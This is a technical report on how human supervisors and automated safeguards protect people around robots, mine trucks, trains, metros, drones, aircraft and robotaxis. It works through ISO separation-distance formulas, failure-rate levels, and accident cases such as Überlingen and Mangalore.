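Some jobs require a person to reach into the robot's area repeatedly, and a fence would interrupt the work each time. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving while a sensor measures the distance between the robot and the person. The robot must slow down or stop early enough to be stationary before the two could touch.

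The 2025 edition has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. It also absorbed most of an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which calculates the distance as follows, assuming constant speeds before braking:

*S = H × (T + B) + R × T + D + C + Z*

H is the person's speed towards the robot, and R is the robot's speed towards the person. T is the time the system takes to react, B is the time the robot takes to brake, and D is how far it travels while braking. C allows for an arm or leg that reaches into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

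Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop:

*S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres*

C and Z are added to that. The person's movement accounts for more than two-thirds of the 0.89 metres, because they keep walking while the robot brakes.

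By the same calculation, a human watcher would be a poor substitute. Every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the distance, so if someone with a stop button took 1.5 seconds to react, it would grow to 4.53 metres, even if they never looked away.

The calculated distance is safe only if its inputs are right. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, explain that designers who cannot measure a person's speed must assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre. In the example, someone running at 3 metres per second would need 1.45 metres, so a system designed for walking may stop too late. Designers must also use worst-case reaction times. When Bricher and Müller used a flashing bulb to measure a camera system's delay, it was longest if the bulb flashed just after the camera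 had taken a picture, because the system then had to process most of another picture before it could react.

The distance is easy to underestimate. In one example, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres for a robot moving at 5 metres per second, before the allowances for the person's position and reach. The calculation assumes that the robot stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.05 metres, but braking at a constant rate, it would travel 0.25 metres in that time. Correcting this raises the distance to about 0.44 metres.

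Large safety distances slow production. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a version of the rule that calculates the robot's maximum speed at each distance. With their values (a walking person, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres), it produces these limits:

| Distance to the person | Maximum speed towards the person |
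|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s |

In a simulation based on recorded human movements, a robot that followed this rule averaged 15 per cent of its planned pace and completed 41 rounds of its task in 15,000 seconds. A robot with a controller that also used the person's acceleration, and could steer around them, completed 994. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of better prediction because the faster robot could leave its planned path, which could make it hit something else in a real factory.

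Another way to keep production moving is to permit contact but limit its force. The robot can then keep working at a reduced speed that should not injure a person it touches. Bricher and Müller combined the two methods and cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment. Their work was a feasibility study, and the system had no safety certificate.

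### A maximum rate of dangerous failure

A protective stop is useful only if it works when someone breaks the beam. Engineers therefore assign each safety function a maximum rate of dangerous failure, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job. A related standard, ISO 13849, defines five performance levels. Certifico lists their limits, which convert to the following intervals for a machine that runs day and night:

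| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1 million | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1 million | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 1,142 years |

The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the hazard. If people are often exposed to a hazard that could kill them and have almost no chance of avoiding it, the function needs level e. If they could avoid it under certain conditions, level d is enough, so human alertness lowers the requirement by only one level.

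ISO 10218-2 lists default levels, which spares designers part of this work. According to IBF Solutions, a protective stop needs level d and an emergency stop only level c, but designers can depart from these defaults after a fuller risk assessment. The lower requirement for the emergency stop makes sense if it is a backup, since a person may not press the button in time.

The 2011 edition generally required a protective function to tolerate a single fault, which usually meant duplicating parts. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices explains that the 2025 edition replaced this blanket requirement with a limit of 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. At that limit, a robot running continuously would average one dangerous failure in about 258 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would average nearly four a year.

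These rates mainly cover hardware failures. The same committee member considers design errors a bigger concern than random hardware faults in complex technology. For example, a very low hardware failure rate would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the car's sensors were working. The rate is more informative for a light curtain, because its task is simple and there is much less software to get wrong.

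Nobody normally sets an equivalent limit for a human watcher, partly because it would be extremely hard to meet. Suppose people enter a robot's area once an hour and the watcher misses one entry in 1,000, a much lower rate than in most vigilance experiments. The watcher would still miss one entry per 1,000 hours, compared with less than one failure per million hours at level d. The comparison is rough because a broken circuit stays broken until someone repairs it, while a watcher who misses one entry may catch the next.

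The chemical and fuel industries have tried to put people and equipment on the same scale. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an accident could begin and multiply that figure by the chance that each safeguard fails. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, described the difficulties from the viewpoint of an engineer at the British safety regulator's laboratory. For equipment with hidden faults, the calculation is simple:

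*average chance of failure when needed = dangerous faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2*

A device that develops 0.02 such faults a year and is tested annually would fail in about 1 per cent of emergencies. For a person, engineers use an estimated probability of error instead, but no annual test can show that someone will be attentive on a quiet night months later. Chambers found that companies often made optimistic claims, used data from unrelated jobs, or considered only whether the operator would detect the hazard and not whether they would act on it. The same operator may also run the process, so one mistake can cause the danger and remove the protection against it.

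The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) calls any such probability a best estimate, because it depends heavily on circumstances. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011) reports that some companies do not count people as a layer of protection, partly because human error rates are hard to measure at a site.

Others give operators limited credit. According to Chambers, the process industry's standard caps the benefit claimed for an ordinary control system, including its operators, at less than a tenfold reduction in risk, which in this report's terms is a risk ratio no better than 0.1. British guidance does accept an operator's independent check as a separate layer of protection if records show that it works. But after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, an electromechanical device replaced operators there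 as the last protection against overfilling a tank.

### Driverless trucks in mines

A driverless mine truck covers too much ground to be fenced in like a robot arm, so mines set aside areas for the trucks and control who enters. Staffed vehicles in these areas carry tags that report their position to the control system. The trucks also have sensors to detect obstacles, including those without tags.

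All three protections can fall short together, as they did in a night-shift collision described in WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. A control room operator had directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not realise that the truck would cross in front. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h, too fast to stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

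The cart's display could show the truck's intended path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of that path when the two vehicles collided. Protection by tag and display therefore depended partly on a person who was also driving. Closing the area to the public did not prevent the collision because both vehicles were allowed to be there.

Heavy trucks also need a long distance to stop. A truck travelling at 40 km/h that takes one second to respond and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 42 metres, or 73 metres if a wet road halves its braking. Automation can also move some of the human work from the truck to the control room. After collisions between driverless trucks in 2019, Fully Loaded quoted the Western Australian regulator as saying that control room operators must make sound decisions and that someone must verify local conditions.

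An automatic stop protects people only if the machine cannot start again while they are near it. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* describes how two driverless trucks stopped, as they were supposed to, when a communications trailer failed. When two operators tried to board the trucks to recover them by hand, the trucks drove forward. In its *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), the regulator WorkSafe Western Australia called for clearly defined states in which people can approach a truck, and for signs that let people in the field recognise those states. It also told mines to consider moving trucks by remote control, so that nobody would need to board them.

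Zones that depend on people following procedure can fail whether or not the truck has a driver. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who watched an empty haul truck leave a controlled area and assumed they could enter for a quick inspection. They did not follow the correct entry process, and a loaded truck hit their vehicle at about 20 km/h.

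A semi-autonomous bulldozer struck a staffed excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* states that a preliminary assessment found no material breach of safety law. Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* reported that rescuers freed the trapped excavator driver, who was unhurt.

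These reports identify weaknesses, but they cannot be used to calculate an accident rate because they omit the hours that trucks worked without trouble. A handful of collisions therefore does not show that driverless trucks are more dangerous than trucks with drivers, which also have accidents. Systematic research started late. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (Pascoe, 2020) was the first study of its kind, and it appeared five years after Western Australia issued its code of practice in 2015.

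### Trains that brake when the driver does not

A train cannot steer around a hazard and may need a kilometre or more to stop. Its driver relies on signals that show in advance whether the track ahead is clear. Positive train control (PTC) acts when the driver misses a signal or ignores a speed limit:

1. A computer on the train determines its position and speed, using satellite positioning and a map of the track.
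2. A radio link supplies the limits ahead, such as the point where the train must stop.
3. The computer calculates how much distance the train needs to brake.
4. It warns the driver when the train is approaching the last point at which it can brake in time.
5. If the driver does not respond, it applies the brakes.

For example, a train travelling at 50 mph and braking at 0.25 m/s² needs about 1,000 metres to stop. A warning 15 seconds before braking must begin would come 335 metres earlier, about 1.3 kilometres from the stopping point. Unlike a safety driver, the computer does not need a view that far ahead, because the railway already has the locations of its trains, speed limits and work sites.

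According to the Federal Railroad Administration's page *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the system prevents four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains passing through wrongly set switches. The list does not include hitting a car stuck on a level crossing or a person walking along the line, and PTC has no general means of detecting either.

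American investigators first raised the idea of positive train control in 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. Congress did not require it until 2008, after a commuter train hit a freight train head-on near Los Angeles and killed 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been texting and passed a red signal.

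The original deadline was the end of 2015. In October of that year, according to the US Department of Transportation, a new law moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. GAO reported that few of the 42 affected railways met the 2018 deadline and nearly all received the extension. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the FRA announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required route miles (Mass Transit, *FRA*, 2020). Industry estimates usually put the cost at around $15 billion, or about $260,000 per route mile.

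The NTSB counts 154 accidents it investigated over about 50 years that PTC could have prevented. GAO cites 22 of these between the 2008 law and 2018, so the delay did real harm. In one, a passenger train derailed in Washington state in December 2017, killing three people and injuring 57, according to TribLive.

These counts are the judgment of an agency that had campaigned for the technology, and they include only accidents it chose to investigate. They also do not measure how much the number of accidents fell after installation. But the judgment is more reliable than a similar claim about pedestrian detection would be, because if a train passed a red signal at a known place, investigators can calculate whether automatic braking would have stopped it.

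### Driverless metros

A fully automated metro has no driver in a cab to see a passenger fall onto the track. Most operators therefore keep passengers off the track with platform doors, which open only when a train is standing behind them. *Automation of the rail*, a 2018 chapter listed by Taylor & Francis, reported that nearly 80 per cent of stations on the world's fully automated lines had such doors.

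Seoul Solution reports 296 deaths on Seoul's subway between 1998 and 2003, before the city began building platform doors. *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors*, from the Community of Metros, an international group of metro operators, estimates that people enter the track about once per million passenger journeys, or about twice a day on a metro with 2 million daily journeys. About 65 per cent of these entries are deliberate, so better warnings would prevent only some of them.

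China Daily (2023) cited a study of Hong Kong between 1997 and 2007 in which railway suicide deaths fell by 79 per cent, and accidents overall by about 68 per cent, after platform doors were installed. The newspaper's summary does not rule out other causes, but a large effect is plausible because a closed door blocks people without having to detect them or predict what they will do. The doors would also help on lines with drivers, so the figures are not evidence that driverless trains themselves are safer.

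Cost and station design limit the use of platform doors. The Community of Metros reports that 70 per cent of its members have few or none, and that for many of them the doors would compete with other essential projects.

### Streets and open sky

The methods that work best in these sectors are the hardest to use in public places. A city cannot put doors along every pavement, and small aircraft may fly nearby while a drone inspects a power line. ISO 10218-2 excludes places open to the public. It also excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile platform carrying a robot, so it does not fully cover a robot that drives around a warehouse, even one closed to the public.

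The separation formula can be applied outside a factory, but the distances it gives are impractical. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² would need to keep about 22 metres from a person walking towards it. The formula assumes that anyone nearby may walk towards the machine at any moment. If that assumption were applied to everyone on the pavement, a car would have to slow to about 10 km/h to pass within 2.5 metres of them. Cars can travel faster only by predicting that most people will stay where they are, and those predictions are sometimes wrong.

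In the air, stopping may not remove the danger, because a hovering drone is still in the path of an approaching aircraft and has to move away. The drone therefore has to detect the aircraft at a distance, whereas a light curtain needs to detect a person only when they reach the beam. At the average climb rate in ASSURE's observer tests, a drone takes about 10 seconds to gain 100 feet of vertical separation. If its software needed one more second to react, it would have to detect an aircraft approaching at 120 knots while it was still about 680 metres away, before any allowance for sensor error.

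Positive train control depends on knowing where every train is, which is possible because one organisation controls the track. The nearest equivalent for drones would be a rule that every aircraft must broadcast its position. That would help drones avoid other aircraft but not people below, and pedestrians are unlikely to carry tags that cars could detect. The mine accidents also suggest caution about relying on tags and procedures, since employees misunderstood or bypassed them even on sites where someone managed both.

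Some public places can be made more like a factory. An operator can fence a drone's landing area, and a city can give driverless shuttles a separate lane. These measures reduce the number of unexpected encounters the machine's sensors must handle, as the scarcity of crewed aircraft does in northern Sweden. But they protect people only inside the boundary, and delivery drones and taxis are useful largely because they can travel beyond it.

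## Using people and automation together

A delivery drone or robotaxi that leaves its fenced yard can still have two safeguards, a person who watches it and sensors that detect hazards. The value of having both depends on whether each catches the hazards the other misses.

### When both miss the same hazard

Suppose a person misses 30 per cent of hazards, a sensor misses 10 per cent, and either can prevent an accident alone. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 per cent of hazards.

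Their failures are not independent if the same conditions make both perform worse. Say half the hazards occur at night, when the person misses 50 per cent and the sensor 18 per cent. By day, the rates are 10 and 2 per cent. The averages are still 30 and 10 per cent, but the joint rate is now (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.02) ÷ 2 = 4.6 per cent. The general formula is

*joint miss rate = person's miss rate × sensor's miss rate + covariance*

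The covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. The night rates are 20 and 8 percentage points above their averages and the day rates are equally far below, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.08, or 1.6 percentage points.

| Situation | Both miss |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 3% |
| Both do worse at night | 4.6% |
| Sensor does better at night (misses 2%, and 18% by day) | 1.4% |
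| Person relies on the sensor and now misses 60%; failures are independent | 6% |
| Person stops watching | 10% |

The third row shows that a sensor with the same average performance can be much more useful if its weaknesses differ from the person's. A camera that needs light is therefore a poor backup for a driver at night. Reflective clothing can make the driver's and the sensor's weaknesses differ, because it helps drivers see roadside workers but can keep some braking systems from detecting them.

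The last two rows show the effect of automation complacency. In the 1992 flight-simulator experiment, automation whose reliability alternated missed about 28 per cent of malfunctions on average. People soon caught more than 80 per cent of those, so fewer than 6 per cent of all malfunctions were missed by both. When the automation's reliability was constant, people caught a smaller share of the malfunctions it missed.

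People outdoors also sometimes detect a hazard before the equipment does, as the drone pilot in Northumberland did.

### An alert that directs the search

If the sensor only warns a person, the person still has to find the hazard and respond. CASA's *Pilots' responsibility for collision avoidance* (2025), advice from Australia's aviation regulator, states that a pilot's search for other aircraft is eight times as effective after an alert. The regulator's magazine repeats the figure in Flight Safety Australia's *Unalerted see and avoid*. It comes from two series of flight tests in the 1980s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which Andrews (1989), in *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition*, compared:

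| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 6 | 24 |
| Encounters | 66 | 64 |
| Other aircraft seen | 57 (86%) | 36 (56%) |
| Median distance when seen | 1.4 nautical miles | 0.99 nautical miles |
| Best-fitting β | 140,000 | 17,000 |

The alerts came from a prototype of TCAS II, whose display showed the other aircraft's position and updated it every second. The displayed direction was typically accurate to about 7 degrees. The factor of eight is the ratio of the two values of β, the measure of search effectiveness in Andrews's model. One second of searching with the display was about as effective as eight seconds without it, which does not mean that pilots saw eight times as many aircraft.

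In *Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition Performance with TCAS II* (1984), Andrews had already explained why a factor of about eight was plausible. An alert can double the time a pilot spends searching and cut the search area to a quarter, and the two effects multiply. At the time, he had only a rough estimate of β for pilots without alerts. The 1986 tests, described in *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991), provided a better estimate.

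The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the display. The six pilots with alerts knew that another aircraft would sometimes intercept them, while the other 24 did not, so expectation may explain part of the difference. CASA also applies the figure to alerted searches in general and describes radio as the main tool for alerting pilots. By Andrews's reasoning, a message without a useful direction might only double the effectiveness of the search.

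The benefit also depends on when the alert arrives. In the earlier example of two aircraft closing at 100 metres per second, a pilot without an alert had a 19 per cent chance of seeing the other aircraft at least 12.5 seconds before impact. If an alert multiplies β by eight from the moment it sounds, the same model gives these results:

| Alert | Chance of seeing the aircraft in time |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
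| 15 seconds before impact | 38% |
| 20 seconds | 57% |
| 40 seconds | 74% |

Andrews made a similar calculation for the Cerritos collision. The airliner's two pilots had a 42 per cent chance of seeing the small Piper at least 12 seconds before impact, assuming both were searching. With a traffic alert from TCAS, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing the Piper in time to avoid it.

The Piper's pilot had a 90 per cent chance of seeing the much larger airliner by the same point, but apparently took no evasive action. Investigators found evidence that he had mistaken one freeway for another and strayed off course. Andrews suggested that he was probably looking to the left for Disneyland, a landmark, while the airliner approached from the right. The model assumes a normal search for other aircraft, so it cannot account for a pilot who is looking for something else.

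Following an alert can make the hazard harder to see. In five of the nine encounters in which alerted pilots failed to see the other aircraft, TCAS had instructed them to climb. Climbing raised the nose, which hid the aircraft passing below. The climb would normally have kept the two aircraft apart, but the pilots could no longer check by eye that the instruction was right.

### The Mangalore collision

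In his 1984 analysis, Andrews assumed that an alert would not help a pilot who was in cloud, misunderstood the alert, was too busy to search, or could not see in the right direction. Several of these conditions probably applied on 19 February 2020, when two light aircraft collided near Mangalore Airport in Victoria, Australia, killing all four pilots. A Travel Air was descending towards the airport, and a Seminole had just taken off. Both were flying under instrument rules in airspace where a controller tells pilots about other traffic but the pilots must keep their aircraft apart.

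The final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 245 | The controller begins a call telling the Travel Air's pilots that the Seminole will soon depart |
| 96 | The controller tells the Seminole's pilots that the Travel Air is 6 nautical miles ahead and descending |
| 91 | The controller receives an automatic conflict alert and judges that the Seminole will pass behind the Travel Air |
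| 29 | A second conflict alert appears |
| 11 | The controller acknowledges it while giving traffic information to another aircraft |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 4,100 feet |

All four pilots therefore knew about the other aircraft, and the controller's equipment had detected the conflict twice. But the pilots did not arrange by radio how to keep apart, and the flight data show no evasive manoeuvre. The ATSB concluded that they had probably not recognised the collision risk. The controller did not intervene further because the pilots knew of each other and were responsible for their own separation, but the pilots did not have the controller's radar picture. The pilots and the controller each knew that the other was involved, but this gave less protection than it appeared to.

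The ATSB's visibility study describes the pilots' traffic information as two to five minutes old in the final moments. Based on the times in the table, it was about four minutes old for the Travel Air and a minute and a half old for the Seminole. In either case, it was too old to show the pilots where to look, because the Seminole had been turning and the direction of the other aircraft had changed.

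Cloud probably hid the aircraft from each other. To find out whether clear weather would have helped, the ATSB scanned similar cockpits with lasers and reconstructed each pilot's view. The Seminole's structure would have hidden the Travel Air from the pilot in the right-hand seat for the last 15 seconds before impact. The pilot on the left could have seen it from about 14.5 seconds before impact, only about 2 seconds more than the FAA estimates a pilot needs to react. Small differences in head position also mattered. If the Travel Air's left-hand pilot had sat 5 centimetres further left and 1 centimetre further back, a window pillar would have hidden the Seminole from 27.5 seconds until 1.5 seconds before impact.

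Both aircraft broadcast their positions, but neither had a receiver for the other's broadcasts. In the ATSB's simulation, an ADS-B In display would have shown each crew the other aircraft 3 minutes and 37 seconds before the collision. About 30 seconds before impact, a voice alert would have given the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height. The pilots could have used that information to change altitude even in cloud, though the simulation does not establish that they would have done so.

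A late call from the controller is less certain to prevent a collision. AAP's *Safety alert may not have stopped fatal crash* reported a coroner's finding that a last-minute alert might not have prevented a fatal collision. The ATSB nevertheless advised controllers to tell pilots about a developing conflict rather than assume they already know.

A conflict alert can also work as intended. *A332 / A332, en-route, near Adelaide South Australia, 2013* describes a controller who had cleared one airliner to climb towards the level of another. When the alert appeared, the controller "instantly recognised" the reason for it. One of the crews had earlier noticed the other aircraft on its collision avoidance display and heard a crew receive clearance to climb, but decided that the clearance could not be for the aircraft on the display.

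### Why false alarms weaken the response

The first Mangalore alert predicted that the aircraft would come within 4.8 nautical miles and 600 feet of each other. Many aircraft can pass safely at that distance, so a controller has to judge which alerts need action. The ATSB found that the controller assessed this alert as the procedures required, and it did not attribute the decision to earlier false alarms. But when any warning system often sounds unnecessarily, people have a reason to check before they act, or to ignore it.

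The reason is partly rational. A person who receives an alert should act if

*chance that the alert is real × harm from ignoring it > cost of acting*

In the earlier drone camera example, only about one alarm in twelve was real. If the possible harm is a fatal collision, a one-in-twelve chance easily justifies a descent. But the operator bears the burden of every unnecessary descent and almost never experiences the harm from ignoring an alarm. After dozens of false alarms from birds, the operator may wait to see the aircraft before moving the drone, which uses up the time the alarm was meant to provide.

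A more sensitive detector can therefore make the combined safeguard worse. Suppose a person misses 30 per cent of hazards without help, and the sensor's performance does not depend on which hazards those are. The remaining miss rate is

*30% × (1 − share the sensor detects × share of alerts the person acts on)*

Suppose a sensor detects 90 per cent of hazards, a person acts on 95 per cent of its alerts, and other safeguards miss 30 per cent of the hazards not stopped this way. About 4.4 per cent of all hazards then go unstopped. If the designer raises detection to 98 per cent but the extra false alarms reduce the response rate to 70 per cent, that figure rises to 9.4 per cent. These response rates are invented, and the right sensor setting depends on how quickly people lose confidence in the alerts.

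Designers can prevent some false alarms by delaying uncertain alerts, though this slightly shortens the warning time. In the system that the ATSB simulated, if a predicted conflict is more than 15 seconds away, a second prediction must confirm it before the alert sounds. James Kuchar, who works on air traffic control, says in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) that TCAS II may now give more unnecessary alerts because aircraft fly close together more often than they did when engineers designed it.

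### The Überlingen collision

A person who may overrule a machine can correct its mistakes, but can also cancel its correct responses. In the first example, a person who catches 70 per cent of the hazards that the machine misses reduces the failure rate from 10 to 3 per cent. If the same person also cancels 5 per cent of the machine's correct responses, the rate rises to 3% + 90% × 5% = 7.5 per cent. If the person cancels more than about 8 per cent of them, the machine would fail less often alone.

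On the clear night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The official report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists 71 deaths. Both aircraft had TCAS, an automated collision-avoidance system, and the crews had also seen each other, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*.

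TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. At almost the same moment, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. One pilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reported that the controller repeated the instruction 14 seconds later and that the crew then acknowledged it. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS was telling the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.

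Either instruction could have worked if both crews had followed the same source. Mixing them was dangerous because TCAS had chosen the Boeing's descent on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. Two aircraft that start at the same height and each move vertically at 25 feet per second are 1,000 feet apart after 20 seconds if one climbs and the other descends, but they stay level if both descend.

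According to Aviation Safety Network, investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the manufacturer's and operators' instructions, were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to treat the collision as simple disobedience by the Tupolev's crew. The Swiss air traffic company had also tolerated, for years, one controller working alone during quiet periods at night while the other rested. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that American rules already gave TCAS priority, while the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules did not address conflicts between TCAS and controllers' instructions.

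According to FlightGlobal, the German investigators argued that TCAS allowed only one procedure, which was for pilots to follow its instruction even if that meant departing from a controller's. ICAO later adopted this rule, so pilots now follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The rule leaves pilots little room to correct a wrong instruction, but it lets each crew predict what the other will do.

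The rule works only if crews trust it under pressure. In later guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA calls an immediate and correct response essential and warns against being reluctant to leave the altitude a controller has assigned.

Human sight can still help prevent a collision after such a conflict. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying a total of 677 people had a near miss in Japan after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that contradicted its TCAS. Albright reports that the pilots saw each other and avoided a collision, although several people were seriously injured. At Überlingen, the crews also saw each other, but their aircraft still collided.

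### Cameras that watch the driver

A partially automated car can use a camera to check where the driver is looking and remind them to watch the road if they look away for too long. Some cars instead measure small forces on the steering wheel, which is a weaker check because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

The Tempe crash shows how much the timing of a reminder matters. If the safety driver's last glance down had begun 6 seconds before impact, a reminder 2 seconds into it would have left her 4 seconds. With her 1.7-second response, she could have braked 2.3 seconds before impact, just before the NTSB's estimated limit of 2 seconds. A reminder 3 seconds into the glance would have been too late.

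Uber's camera only recorded the safety driver, so one that reacted immediately when she looked away could have done more. But a 2-second limit on looking away from the road would also trigger reminders when drivers glance at a mirror or read a road sign, and drivers may start to treat these reminders as false alarms.

A reminder can restore a driver's gaze more easily than their attention. In Jenkins's 1958 experiment, short interruptions greatly reduced the decline in detection, which gives some reason for optimism. But a driver who looks up after each reminder and then returns to a phone has learned how to stop the reminders, and a camera-based system may never remind a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else.

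Tesla's recall was a large practical test of measures to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, during NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States for a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks and suspended the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

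Those crashes show that the reminders did not keep every driver attentive. Determining whether the update reduced the crash rate would also require the number of miles driven with Autopilot on similar roads before and after the update. The evidence therefore supports using driver monitoring as an aid, but gives no reason to assume that it makes a supervising driver reliable.

### One person for many machines

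A remote worker can help more than one vehicle because most vehicles need no help at any given moment. The practical limit depends on how often they ask and how long each request takes:

*share of time busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request*

Suppose each vehicle asks for help once every two hours and each request takes 3 minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary widely, standard queueing theory gives these approximate waits for one worker:

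| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 9 minutes |

The wait for help grows much faster than the number of vehicles. If two people shared the requests from 40 vehicles, the average wait would be about 1 minute instead of 3. But help that arrives a minute later cannot prevent an imminent collision. One person can serve many vehicles only if each vehicle detects hazards itself and can wait safely for an answer.

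The calculation also assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff about what to do at dark signals, and that a spike in these requests caused delays. A ratio of vehicles to staff that works on an average day may be far too high when one event affects the whole fleet.

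Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from the car, which continues to drive itself. A wrong answer can override the car's correct response, as it did with the school bus in Austin. Remote assistants also depend largely on the car's own cameras, so darkness, dirt or a blocked view can affect the assistant and the car at once.

A lighter workload does not guarantee a better response. A worker who handles requests constantly may rush them, while one who only watches several quiet vehicles has the same difficulty staying alert as a safety driver, with a poorer view. Having vehicles request help gives the worker a clear task, but a vehicle cannot request help with a hazard it has not detected.

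### Robotaxis with and without a monitor on board

When Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, it placed an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. Waymo was already operating there with no employee on board. The crash records from 2025 and 2026 cannot isolate the monitor's effect, so comparing the two services does not directly test whether a person on board still helps.

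One reason is that NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive, so the reports alone do not give a crash rate. Even with the mileage, a small fleet's crash rate is uncertain. If a monitored fleet had 5 crashes in 500,000 miles, its rate would be 10 per million miles, but the plausible range would be about 3 to 23. The two fleets may also drive on different streets, at different speeds and at different times of day.

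Companies also differ in how they report crashes. A crash report may concern a serious injury or a scrape in a car park, and readers need a description to tell who or what caused the crash. In 2025, Tesla withheld its crash descriptions from the public as confidential business information, while Waymo published far more detail. Neither company's crash count includes the collisions that a monitor prevented, which are the main evidence of a monitor's value.

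The most serious difficulty in comparing crash rates with and without monitors is that companies tend to keep monitors in cars whose software is less proven. Suppose one company's immature software would cause 20 crashes per million miles on its own, and monitors prevent half of them, leaving 10. If another company's mature software causes 5 per million miles without monitors, a simple comparison would make monitors appear to double the crash rate, even though they halved it in the first company's cars.

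A fair test of human monitors would assign them at random to cars with the same software and routes. Companies could learn nearly as much by recording every intervention and simulating what the car would have done without it. This would also count unnecessary or harmful interventions, but the results would depend on how realistically the simulation represented other people on the road.

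## What the rules require and the case for and against mandates

No regulator has had a randomised test of human monitors to draw on, so lawmakers have had to choose between human monitoring and automated equipment on weaker evidence. Their choices differ by sector. American drone law relies on human observers, new cars will soon have to brake automatically, and ships must have a lookout however much equipment they carry.

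### Watching as the default for American drones

Part 107, the set of US rules for drones under 55 pounds, requires the pilot to be able to see the drone with the naked eye (or glasses) throughout the flight. An optional visual observer can do the continuous watching, but the pilot must still be able to see the drone, so an observer does not extend the drone's legal range. The drone must give way to all other aircraft but is not required to carry equipment to detect them.

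Part 107 sets no maximum collision rate for this arrangement and no minimum distance at which the pilot or observer must spot an aircraft. The ASTM standard for detect and avoid equipment is stricter, and the crews in ASSURE's observer trials would have failed it.

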